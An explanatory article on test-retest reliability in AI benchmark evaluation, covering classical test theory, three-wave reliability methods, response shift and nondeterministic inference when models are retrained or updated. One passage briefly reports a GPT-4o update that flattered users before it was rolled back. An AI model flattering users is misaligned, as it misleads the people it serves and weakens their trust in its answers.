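# Test-retest reliability when AI models are retrained or fine-tuned between evaluations

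## What test-retest reliability assumes

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeated administrations of the same test agree when nothing about the thing tested has changed. Psychologists developed the idea in the early twentieth century for ability tests and questionnaires. It now matters to people who evaluate AI models because they compare a model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) from one month to the next. Test-retest reliability assumes that the model stays the same between evaluations, but a company that offers a language model often alters it in that time, sometimes without changing the model's name.

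Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly in March. The developer updates it in May, and in June it scores 73%. The three-point difference could be a real improvement. It could also be random variation of the kind that two runs of the March model would have shown. Or the model could have improved by six points, with an unlucky run in June hiding half of the gain. To choose among these explanations, an evaluator needs to know how much the score varies when the model stays the same. Evaluators usually start with classical test theory.

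### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory begins with the equation X = T + E. A subject's observed score (X) is the sum of a true score (T) and some measurement error (E). *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* defines a person's true score as the mean of their distribution of possible scores over replications of a test under identical circumstances. Error is the difference between an observed score and that mean, so errors average zero by definition. A true score can be undeserved. If a model memorized half of a benchmark's answers during training, its true score on that benchmark is high, and repeating the test will keep producing high scores.

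Nobody can carry out the endless repetitions with people. *Rejoinder*, a 2021 contribution to a debate among psychometricians, describes the repeated testing of one person as a "thought model" that can't be run as an experiment, because memory and practice would affect the later results. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* recounts how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld avoided this problem by imagining a person who is brainwashed between sittings. A language model is close to Lazarsfeld's imagined person, because an evaluator can put the same questions to one snapshot (a fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts) in a hundred separate conversations without changing the weights.

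Reliability, in this theory, belongs to a group of subjects. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of E)

Reliability ranges from 0, where all differences between subjects' scores are error, to 1, where they are all real. Nobody observes the true scores, T, so evaluators have to estimate reliability, most directly by testing the whole group twice and correlating the two sets of scores. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (Groh, 2025) gives the algebra. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the two sets of scores covary only because they share the same true scores. Their covariance then equals the variance of T, and dividing it by the total variance gives the reliability exactly. Researchers conventionally treat 0.7 as acceptable, 0.8 as good and 0.9 as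 excellent.

The coefficient has no units. To get back to points on the test, evaluators use the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores across the group. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement is 5 × √0.10, or about 1.6 points.

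### The conditions behind the coefficient

The algebra goes through only if several conditions hold, and the two sets of scores cannot show whether they do.

The test has to be the same on both occasions. For a language model, the test includes the questions, the wording of the instructions, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the scoring method. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, reserves the term test-retest reliability for the same prompt "in identical versions and settings".

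Test-retest reliability assumes that true scores don't change between tests. Psychologists know that people rarely meet this assumption. According to Groh, even traits that researchers regard as stable show correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 over time. The Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, has test-retest values of 0.76 to 0.84 across eight weeks, which *From Prompts to Constructs* offers as a benchmark for language-model research. These values are presumably below 1 partly because of measurement error and partly because people changed over the eight weeks. An unchanged model is not subject to the second effect, so comparing it with people makes it look better than it should.

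Test-retest reliability assumes that errors are independent of the true scores and of each other. Anything accidental that shifts a subject's score in the same direction on both days will be mistaken for true score and raise the correlation. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes how this can happen with models. Some research software stores a model's reply and returns it when the same question is asked again. The second "run" then repeats every lucky and unlucky answer from the first, so the perfect agreement is no evidence of reliability.

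The errors should also be equal in size on the two occasions. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* points out that classical theory lets the error variance differ from one subject to another. A single standard error of measurement for a whole group is then an average, which may be inaccurate for some members. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that once every question is easy for the best models, a benchmark can keep a high overall reliability and still distinguish poorly between them.

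Finally, test-retest reliability assumes that subjects learn nothing from the first test that helps them on the second. This is the only one of these conditions that models meet better than people, who remember questions. An unchanged model snapshot retains nothing from the first test if the second starts in a fresh conversation. But a new version may have been trained on the old questions and their answers, which would reintroduce the practice effect.

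### What an update can change

People use the word "update" for several operations. In retraining, a developer produces new weights by running the training process again from the beginning or from some early point. In fine-tuning, the developer trains existing weights further on a smaller body of material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes a new version of a ChatGPT model. It starts with a base model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind, all under the name GPT-4o. Retraining and fine-tuning both break the condition that true scores stay constant. They can also break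 the condition about learning from the first sitting if the test has leaked into the new training material.

A developer can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, for example by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, instructing the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When the company later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company reversed the change four days after releasing it. Developers can also change default settings. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced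 how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering, and in the process lowered one setting by mistake. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company restored that setting on February 4.

Such a change breaks a different condition depending on what the evaluator set out to test. A new system prompt makes it a different test if the evaluator is interested in the weights, but if they are interested in the product that customers use, the test is the same and the true score has changed. Either reading is defensible, but the evaluator has to choose one before calling a three-point difference measurement error or a real change.

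Serving software is the layer of programs and hardware that runs the weights and turns their output into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in this layer in August and September 2025. One of them sent requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers, affecting about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a misconfigured server tended to stay there. An evaluator who tested the model during this fault could have reached either a working server or a misconfigured one, where many answers could go wrong together. A fault like this lowers the average score, makes errors larger on one test occasion than on the other, and makes those errors correlated. Anthropic had not retrained anything, and its own evaluations, which it later called noisy, did not detect the degradation.

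Developers also combine these operations. In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the weights behind GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users, changed its system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring the old weights on Monday. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again.

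Lin puts consistency across model updates under its own heading, "parameter and version stability", and remarks that classical psychometrics has no parallel for it. But Lin also lists silent updates among the disturbances that affect test-retest reliability. This is sound practical advice, since a model may be updated between runs without the evaluator knowing, but it counts the same event under two headings. If an update shifts the average score that a model would get over endless repetitions, it has changed the model's true score. The resulting disagreement between two runs belongs under stability, which is how far true scores keep their order between two occasions, as distinct from how precisely the test measures them.

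### A worked example

If a large group of models has true scores on some benchmark with a variance of 80, and the error variance is 20, the observed scores have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Reliability is 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80, and the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.20, about 4.5 points. If the evaluator reruns the benchmark and nothing has changed, the two sets of scores should correlate at 0.80.

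Now suppose every developer updates its model between the two sittings. The resulting changes in true scores average zero, have a variance of 20 and are uncorrelated with the original true scores. At the second sitting, true scores have a variance of 100 and observed scores a variance of 120, but the covariance between the two sittings is still 80, the original true-score variance. The correlation is therefore 80 ÷ √(100 × 120), or 0.73. An evaluator who took this for the reliability would wrongly conclude that the benchmark had become noisier. The error variance is still 20, and reliability at the second sitting has risen to 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83, because the models' true scores now differ more.

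Suppose instead that every update adds exactly 10 points. Adding a constant does not change a correlation, so it stays at 0.80, and a reader who looked only at the coefficient would think the scores had not changed.

| Between the two sittings | Correlation | Standard error of measurement | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Independent true changes, variance 20 | 0.73 | 4.5 | 0 |
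| Every model gains 10 points | 0.80 | 4.5 | +10 |

Groh derives the general rule behind the middle row. When true scores shift and the variances are the same on both occasions, the test-retest correlation equals stability multiplied by reliability. In Groh's simulations, a test with an excellent reliability of 0.90 and a stability of 0.70 had a test-retest correlation of 0.63, below the usual threshold for an acceptable test. Positively correlated errors raise the test-retest correlation by the correlation between errors multiplied by the error share of the variance. A test-retest correlation of 0.60 could therefore come from a good test (reliability 0.80, stability 0.75) or a poor one (reliability 0.60, stability 0.80, errors correlated at 0.30). Two sittings give one correlation, and testing more models only makes the estimate of it more precise. Separating reliability, stability and error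 correlation requires other information, such as a third sitting.

The bottom row has a counterpart in sports science. *Quantifying Test-Retest Reliability Using the Intraclass Correlation Coefficient and the SEM* (Weir, 2005) constructs data for eight people who lift about 16 kg (10%) more on the second day than on the first. A reliability coefficient that excludes such shifts is 0.998, and versions that count the shift as error are still about 0.90. Anyone who reports a coefficient should therefore include the change in the average.

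### One updated model

An evaluator cannot compute a correlation for the model that went from 70% to 73%, because a correlation requires scores from more than one model. The evaluator could use a coefficient from a study of many models, but that coefficient measures how consistently the benchmark orders a group, and an update to one model barely affects it. If one average model among a hundred gains 10 points and the other ninety-nine are unchanged, the expected correlation in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.796.

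A borrowed coefficient also depends on how much the original group varied. If the benchmark in the example were run on closely matched models, whose true scores had a variance of 10 rather than 80, reliability would drop to 0.33 with the same error variance of 20. The standard error of measurement would still be 4.5 points. Weir shows the same effect with two invented groups of lifters whose individual changes from one day to the next are identical. The coefficient is 0.95 for the group that varies widely in strength and 0.54 for the group with similar strength, with a standard error of 7.6 kg in both. For this reason, *Statistical methods for assessing measurement error (reliability)*, a review for sports medicine, advises caution in applying a test-retest correlation to a new sample, and even in accepting a value above 0.9 as adequate.

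A version of this mistake has already appeared in AI evaluation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines coefficients that researchers report for an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. In one case the coefficient was 0.52, but a scorer that made no errors would have received the same value, because the collection of answers largely determined it. The coefficient therefore does not show that the judge was mediocre.

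For a single model, the standard error of measurement is more useful than the reliability coefficient. It is in points, and it depends much less on which other models are tested. It also gives a threshold for change. Both scores contain error, so the spread of a difference is √2 times the spread of one score. Weir therefore multiplies the standard error of measurement by 1.96 × √2 to get the smallest difference that an evaluator can treat as real with 95% confidence. For the textbook benchmark, whose standard error is 1.6 points, the threshold is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 70% to 73% falls short. If the standard error were 1 point, the threshold would be about 2.8 points, and the same rise would exceed it.

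The result then depends on how the standard error was estimated. The estimate should come from repeated runs of a similar model on the same benchmark, with no updates between runs, so that it includes only error such as the randomness in a model's answers. If the comparison reuses the same questions, those runs should too. In the worked example, an evaluator who estimated the standard error from the differences between the two sittings, with the independent updates in between, would get 5.5 points instead of 4.5. That estimate would include real changes as well as error, making the next real change harder to detect.

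## How psychometrics separates error from real change

Psychologists cannot hold a person fixed between tests, so they have to estimate measurement error from the scores of people who may also have changed. Cronbach's *Test "Reliability"* (1947) explains the difficulty by comparing psychology with physics. A physicist who measures a metal rod ten times can assume that the rod keeps its length and that one reading does not affect the next, so the spread of the readings is the error. Psychologists can assume neither, because behavior keeps shifting and taking a test can change how a person answers it later.

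Cronbach found that people used the word "reliability" for at least four different quantities. All of them count chance effects, such as a lucky guess or a moment of inattention, as error. They differ in whether they also count score differences that arise because the person changed or because the second test's questions required different knowledge.

| Cronbach's name | Comparison | What counts as error |
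|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical self-correlation | Same questions, same moment | Chance |
| Coefficient of equivalence | Matched questions, same moment | Chance and question-specific knowledge |
| Coefficient of stability | Same questions, two occasions | Chance and change in the person |
| Coefficient of stability and equivalence | Matched questions, two occasions | Chance, question-specific knowledge and change in the person |

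Of the four reliability coefficients, the self-correlation is normally the largest for a given test, and the coefficient of stability and equivalence is the smallest. Cronbach thought all four useful and objected only to using one as an estimate of another. Some physiological measurements, for example, agree closely when researchers compare two halves of one session but poorly when they repeat the session later. The instrument may still be accurate, since the body may have changed between sessions.

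The self-correlation is the closest to test-retest reliability in the strict sense, where the thing tested has not changed. It is hypothetical for people because nobody can take the same test twice at the same moment. When psychologists give a test twice and correlate the scores, they get what Cronbach called the coefficient of stability, which, despite its name, reflects measurement error as well as stability.

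### One correlation, two unknowns

The correlation between two sittings equals reliability multiplied by stability if errors are independent (Groh's rule). A correlation of 0.72 could therefore mean a reliability of 0.80 and a stability of 0.90, or the reverse.

Changing the interval between sittings does not separate error from real change. *Two Path Analytic Models Of Test Retest Reliability* warns that reliability can look too high when the retest comes after a few days and too low when it comes after several months. People presumably remember their answers over the short interval and change over the long one.

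Observed change can be mostly error even when the error rate is modest. Smith and Stephenson's *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* gives a hypothetical example using a yes-or-no question for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. In the example, 10% of people really change their answer between two interviews, and each interview records 10% of answers wrongly. The two interviews then disagree for 24.4% of people. About two-thirds of those people (16.2% of the sample) have not changed. Error hides a real change in another 1.8% of the sample. The same arithmetic would apply to benchmark questions that two versions of a model each get right or wrong.

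### Heise's third occasion

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate measurement error from real change by testing people three times. Real change can accumulate over time, but independent errors do not. The first and third scores should therefore agree less than scores from neighboring tests if people drift, and just as well if all the disagreement is error.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, set out the formulas. Let R be the reliability, s12 the stability from the first sitting to the second, and s23 the stability from the second to the third. The three correlations between observed scores are then:

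r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

The last line holds if the true score at the third sitting depends on the first only through the second, so that stability over the whole period is the product of the two shorter stabilities. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

R = r12 × r23 ÷ r13

The stabilities follow in the same way: s12 = r13 ÷ r23 and s23 = r13 ÷ r12.

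Suppose r12 is 0.72, r23 is 0.76 and r13 is 0.684. The reliability is 0.72 × 0.76 ÷ 0.684, or 0.80. The stability is 0.684 ÷ 0.76, or 0.90, over the first interval and 0.684 ÷ 0.72, or 0.95, over the second. With only the first two sittings, researchers would have had just the 0.72 correlation and could not have separated error from real change.

*Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models* (Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues, 2014) lists the assumptions of this method, which belongs to the family usually called quasi-simplex models. Errors must be unrelated to true scores and to errors at other sittings. Change must depend only on the latest state. Reliability must be the same on every occasion, because three correlations cannot determine more than three unknowns.

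Updating an AI model can violate the requirement of equal reliability. In the earlier worked example, independent updates raised the variance of true scores from 80 to 100 while the error variance stayed at 20, so reliability rose from 0.80 to 0.83. *The estimation of measurement error in panel data* (1970), by David Wiley and James Wiley, proposed a variant that assumes equal error variance instead. It uses covariances, which keep the units of the test. The true-score variance at the second sitting equals the covariance of sittings 1 and 2 times the covariance of sittings 2 and 3, divided by the covariance of sittings 1 and 3.

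If the models in the example go through another round of independent updates of the same size, those covariances are 80, 100 and 80. The true-score variance at the second sitting is then 80 × 100 ÷ 80 = 100. Subtracting it from the observed variance of 120 gives the correct error variance of 20 and a standard error of measurement of 4.5 points. Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.83 on the same data, which is correct only for the second sitting.

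The two methods give identical results unless the observed variance changes, in which case the Wileys' version attributes the change to true scores. That is right in this example but would be wrong if errors had grown. It could also be wrong for models near the top of a benchmark, because a model that answers almost every question correctly every time has little random error in its score.

Neither version detects a shift that everyone shares, because stability concerns only rank order. Hout and Hastings found that the share of Americans with "hardly any" confidence in financial institutions rose from 15% in 2006 to 42% in 2010. The stability of individual answers still averaged 0.72 per two-year interval, because people largely kept the same rank order as confidence fell.

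### How far the estimates can be trusted

Hout and Hastings applied Heise's method to 265 survey items, using answers from people interviewed in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Many results were sensible, such as stabilities close to 1 for facts that cannot change, like month of birth. But five items had estimated reliabilities of around 1.1, above the possible maximum of 1, and one had an estimated reliability of 10.0. That item asked about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. The 2008 election changed who those people were, so answers from 2006 and 2010 were almost uncorrelated. Heise's formula divides by that correlation, which inflated the estimate.

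*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) uses real and simulated data to identify two general weaknesses. One is that the estimates vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. If reliability is 0.80 and each stability is only 0.30, neighboring sittings correlate at 0.24 and the first and third at 0.072. An error of 0.03 in the first-third correlation would move the estimated reliability to 0.56 or 1.37, depending on its direction. With a hundred subjects, chance often moves a correlation by more than 0.03.

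The other weakness is that even minor departures from the rule that change depends only on the latest state can badly bias the estimate. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, argues that this has misled researchers who study how people follow the news. If people depart from their habits and then return to them, the first and third scores correlate more strongly than the rule predicts, so the formula underestimates reliability and overestimates stability. For example, if adjacent scores correlate at 0.65 and the first and third at 0.60, the formula gives a reliability of 0.70 and a stability of 0.92 between adjacent scores. If the true reliability were 0.90, that stability would be only 0.72.

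Long suggests checking the rule by predicting the third score from both earlier ones. If the first score still helps predict the third once the second is included, the rule has probably failed. But this can also happen when the rule holds. In the worked example with correlations of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.684, the rule holds exactly, yet the first score receives a standardized weight of 0.28 because the second score contains error and the first adds information about the true score at the second test. Long reports that survey data on media use clearly violate the rule, but this check alone cannot establish that.

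With more sittings, researchers can test how well the method fits, but a good fit can also mislead. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, used the Science Citation Index to count the articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years. The method fitted the four counts very well and gave a reliability of about 0.64 and a stability of 0.95. Neither figure was believable, because clerical mistakes in the index would have had to produce over a third of the variance, and the chemists' relative output would have had to stay almost constant from year to year.

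Hargens and colleagues therefore counted one year's articles again in a separate index, *Chemical Abstracts*. They preferred the explanation that each chemist had a fairly stable propensity to publish, and that actual output varied around it from year to year. If so, the Science Citation Index had a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of the articles published in one year, and about 0.64 as a measure of the propensity. A rival explanation, in which the two indexes made largely the same mistakes, fitted all the data equally well, but they rejected it because the indexes came from separate organizations.

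Cernat and colleagues' findings are more favorable to Heise's method. When they used five sittings of the British Household Panel Survey to relax several assumptions in turn, the results differed in only 4 of 22 cases, so the method often works for survey questions. But extra sittings reveal only some kinds of failure. In the chemists' data, a second measurement on the same occasion revealed the problem, whereas a fourth year of data did not.

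### Lasting and temporary differences

Latent state-trait theory makes the distinction that Hargens and colleagues needed part of the definition of a score. Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, divide the true score on a given occasion into a lasting part, the trait, and a temporary departure from it:

observed score = trait + occasion-specific departure + measurement error

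Dividing the variance of each part by the total variance gives its share. The trait's share is the consistency of the test, and the share of the temporary departure is its occasion-specificity. Together they make up the reliability:

reliability = consistency + occasion-specificity

Suppose the variances of the lasting trait, the temporary departures from it and the measurement error are 60, 20 and 20. Reliability is then 0.80, of which 0.60 is consistency and 0.20 is occasion-specificity. If the trait does not change and the temporary departures are unrelated, two sittings will correlate at 0.60. The test is better at measuring how anxious someone is today than how anxious they usually are. According to Nacke and Mayer, a questionnaire on anxiety as a lasting trait should have high consistency, while one on momentary anxiety should have high occasion-specificity.

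To estimate the parts, researchers typically take several measurements on each occasion. One answer that differs from the others looks like error, but if all of a person's answers shift together for a day and then shift back, the occasion is more likely the cause. Nacke and Mayer illustrate this with 114 working adults who had rated themselves on adjectives such as "glorious" and "superior" up to twice a day for two weeks.

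A hosted AI model can have temporary states too. Under latent state-trait theory, the effect of Claude Sonnet 4's misconfigured servers would be part of the true score for that occasion, although an evaluator interested only in the weights would count it as error.

### When the scale changes its meaning

The methods so far assume that a score means the same thing on every occasion. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organizations, distinguished real change from two kinds of change in meaning. In recalibration, or beta change, people keep the same concept but use the response scale differently. In reconceptualization, or gamma change, their understanding of the concept changes.

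Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define response shift, a term from health research, as occurring whenever a change in the thing measured does not fully explain the observed change. They distinguish it from measurement error because it is systematic. In their example, a patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then suffers renal colic, an extreme acute pain, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Asking again the next day would probably produce another 3, so a small standard error of measurement does not rule out response shift.

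The term comes from a 1979 education study by Howard and colleagues. Participants in a program designed to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the program had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants had adopted a stricter standard, so they proposed asking people at the end to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings would use the same standard. But this "then-test" relies on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember their starting point as worse than it was.

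Researchers can also use the pattern of answers to check whether a test's meaning has changed between occasions. Measurement invariance means that a given level of ability or distress produces the same expected answers on both occasions. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* (Jabrayilov, Emons and colleagues, 2017) tested for it in 450 psychiatric outpatients who completed a distress questionnaire before and after therapy.

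The researchers first checked for reconceptualization, because comparing levels makes sense only if the questionnaire measures the same thing both times. They used factor analysis, which finds the fewest underlying dimensions that adequately explain how the answers correlate. Three dimensions were enough on both occasions, and the questions related to them in nearly the same way, so the researchers concluded that no reconceptualization had occurred.

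They then tested each question for recalibration. In their statistical model, each question has a slope, which describes how sharply its answers distinguish more distressed patients from less distressed ones, and several thresholds. Each threshold is the level of distress at which a patient has a 50% chance of choosing a particular response or any higher one. The researchers compared a version of the model that kept a question's slope and thresholds the same before and after therapy with a version that let them differ. If the second version fits significantly better, the question's meaning has probably changed. Two questions failed this test, but the effect on patients' change scores was negligible.

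To put both occasions on one scale, this comparison needs anchor questions whose meaning has not changed. If every question shifted by the same amount, the shift would look like a real change in distress.

Recalibration matters less for a benchmark with a fixed answer key than for a questionnaire, because the model does not rate itself. Recalibration can still affect an LLM judge, however. Leaked questions are the closest counterpart to reconceptualization. If a new version has memorized the answers, questions that used to measure reasoning now measure recall. Evaluators can investigate this with fresh questions and with invariance tests on groups of models.

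### What carries over to AI models

A fixed snapshot, tested in fresh conversations, comes close to meeting both conditions that Cronbach thought only physicists could rely on. Evaluators can therefore measure error directly by running the same snapshot repeatedly, without needing Heise's third occasion to infer it. Suppose a group of models is tested twice before an update and the two runs correlate at 0.80. If scores from before and after the update correlate at 0.72, and reliability has not changed, stability is 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.90. This calculation makes no assumption about how later changes depend on earlier ones. Rerunning the updated models would show whether reliability had changed.

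An evaluator who has kept the old snapshot can also retest it alongside the new one. This does what Howard's then-test tried to do, without relying on memory. Alternating the two snapshots on the same day, with the same questions, software and judge, should expose both to similar temporary conditions. If the old snapshot scored 70% in March and scores 72% in June with the same weights, the difference comes from either measurement error or a change in the testing conditions. More runs can help to tell these apart.

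This approach requires access to the old weights or to a hosted version that does not change. A product name is not enough, because the model offered under the name GPT-4o has changed. The reruns must also vary whatever the evaluator wants to count as error. Ten runs within one hour show how much the model's answers vary by chance, but little about how they differ between days.

Methods that rely on a population of subjects transfer less well to AI models. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, and even that is very few for estimating a correlation. In Groh's simulations, when stability was 0.50, even a test with a reliability of 0.90 needed more than 500 subjects to keep the standard deviation of the test-retest correlation below 0.025. Successive versions are also not independent subjects, because they often share training data and methods, and one may be built from another.

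Developers also choose which versions to release, so the released versions are not a random sample. If a developer picks a version for its high score on a benchmark, that score probably includes some good luck, and a rerun will tend to score lower.

AI development also breaks the assumption that change depends only on the latest state. A developer may build a new version from an older base model, or withdraw an update and restore the previous weights, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Suppose every developer in a group updates its model and then withdraws the update. If the stability across the update is 0.90 and the benchmark's reliability is 0.80, consecutive sittings correlate at 0.72, but the first and third correlate at 0.80 because the weights are the same. Heise's formula would then give a reliability of 0.65 and put each stability at 1.11, above the maximum of 1.

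Correlational methods remain useful for studying a benchmark across many developers' models if the sample is large and not dominated by closely related models. An evaluator who tracks one product has only one subject and can instead use the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change in score by the standard error of the difference.

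## Repeated runs of an unchanged model

When a model with unchanged weights scores differently on the same test, the difference comes from how the software generates the answers or from how they are scored.

### Why identical weights give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a score, y, to every possible token, and the software draws one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(y/T). T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. If one token is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is four times as likely at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

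An unchanged model often doesn't give the same answer when it is sent the same prompt again. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which an open-weight model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

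The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs an enormous number of additions to produce a single token. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model.

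These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, the probability was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another, it was 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the model wrote "have", and the two answers diverged from there.

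Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results. Its main evidence is that all 1,000 answers about Feynman became identical once its researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions. In a speed test, the fix increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same approach into SGLang, a program for serving models.

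### How far scores move

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic measurement in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart. With worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of 100 college mathematics questions. A smaller Llama model gave identical results in every run on the researchers' own computers, without the usual speed optimizations, which fits the batching explanation. The figures are a poor guide to current evaluations because the models are now old and each task had fewer than 300 questions.

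Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools. They paired three open-weight models with two such programs and ran each pair ten times at each of two temperatures on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature zero never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each agent then reacted to the results of its own earlier steps.

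With this much variation, detecting a small improvement takes many runs, and halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number needed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Variation is smaller on many conventional benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of these results varied by less than 1 point between runs. The exceptions were mostly on small benchmarks, including one with 100 questions where the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Benchmark size also helps to explain a result from Yuan and colleagues, who ran one reasoning model at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch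 size. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation was 9 points on AIME'24 but only 1 point on MATH500. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. With 32-bit numbers, which round less, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.1 points on MATH500.

When an unchanged model repeats a benchmark, the variation in its score comes from the questions it gets right in some runs but not others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 programming scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passing came from the other 16.

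### Two kinds of uncertainty in a score

Rerunning an unchanged model on the same questions shows how much its score varies because its answers differ between runs, but not how much the score depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and divides a score's variance between these two sources. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction noise (from the answers) and data noise (from the choice of questions).

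When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question. This is a paired comparison. For n questions, with K answers per question from each of the models A and B, Miller's formula gives:

standard error of the difference = √[(ω² + σA² ÷ K + σB² ÷ K) ÷ n]

Here σA² and σB² are the average within-question variances of the two models. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, its within-question variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is always right or always wrong. The other term, ω², is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' expected scores. It is zero if B is better than A by the same amount on every question.

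Suppose an evaluator runs one snapshot twice on 500 questions, and the snapshot has an accuracy of 70% and an average within-question variance of 0.08. A model would have these figures if it always got 270 questions right, always got 70 wrong and had an even chance on the remaining 160. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-4o got some data-science questions right in about half of 100 runs. The evaluator's two runs use the same model, so ω² is zero. With one answer per question in each run, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √[(0.08 + 0.08) ÷ 500], or 1.8 points. With four answers per question in each run, it falls to √[(0.02 + 0.02) ÷ 500], or 0.9 points.

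An evaluator who ignored the pairing would use only the overall accuracy and get √[2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500], or 2.9 points. That formula applies when each run has its own random set of questions, one of which might be easier. Here both runs use the same questions, so their difficulty cancels out.

| Method | Standard error | Smallest difference significant at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
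| Paired, one answer per question | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Paired, four answers per question | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

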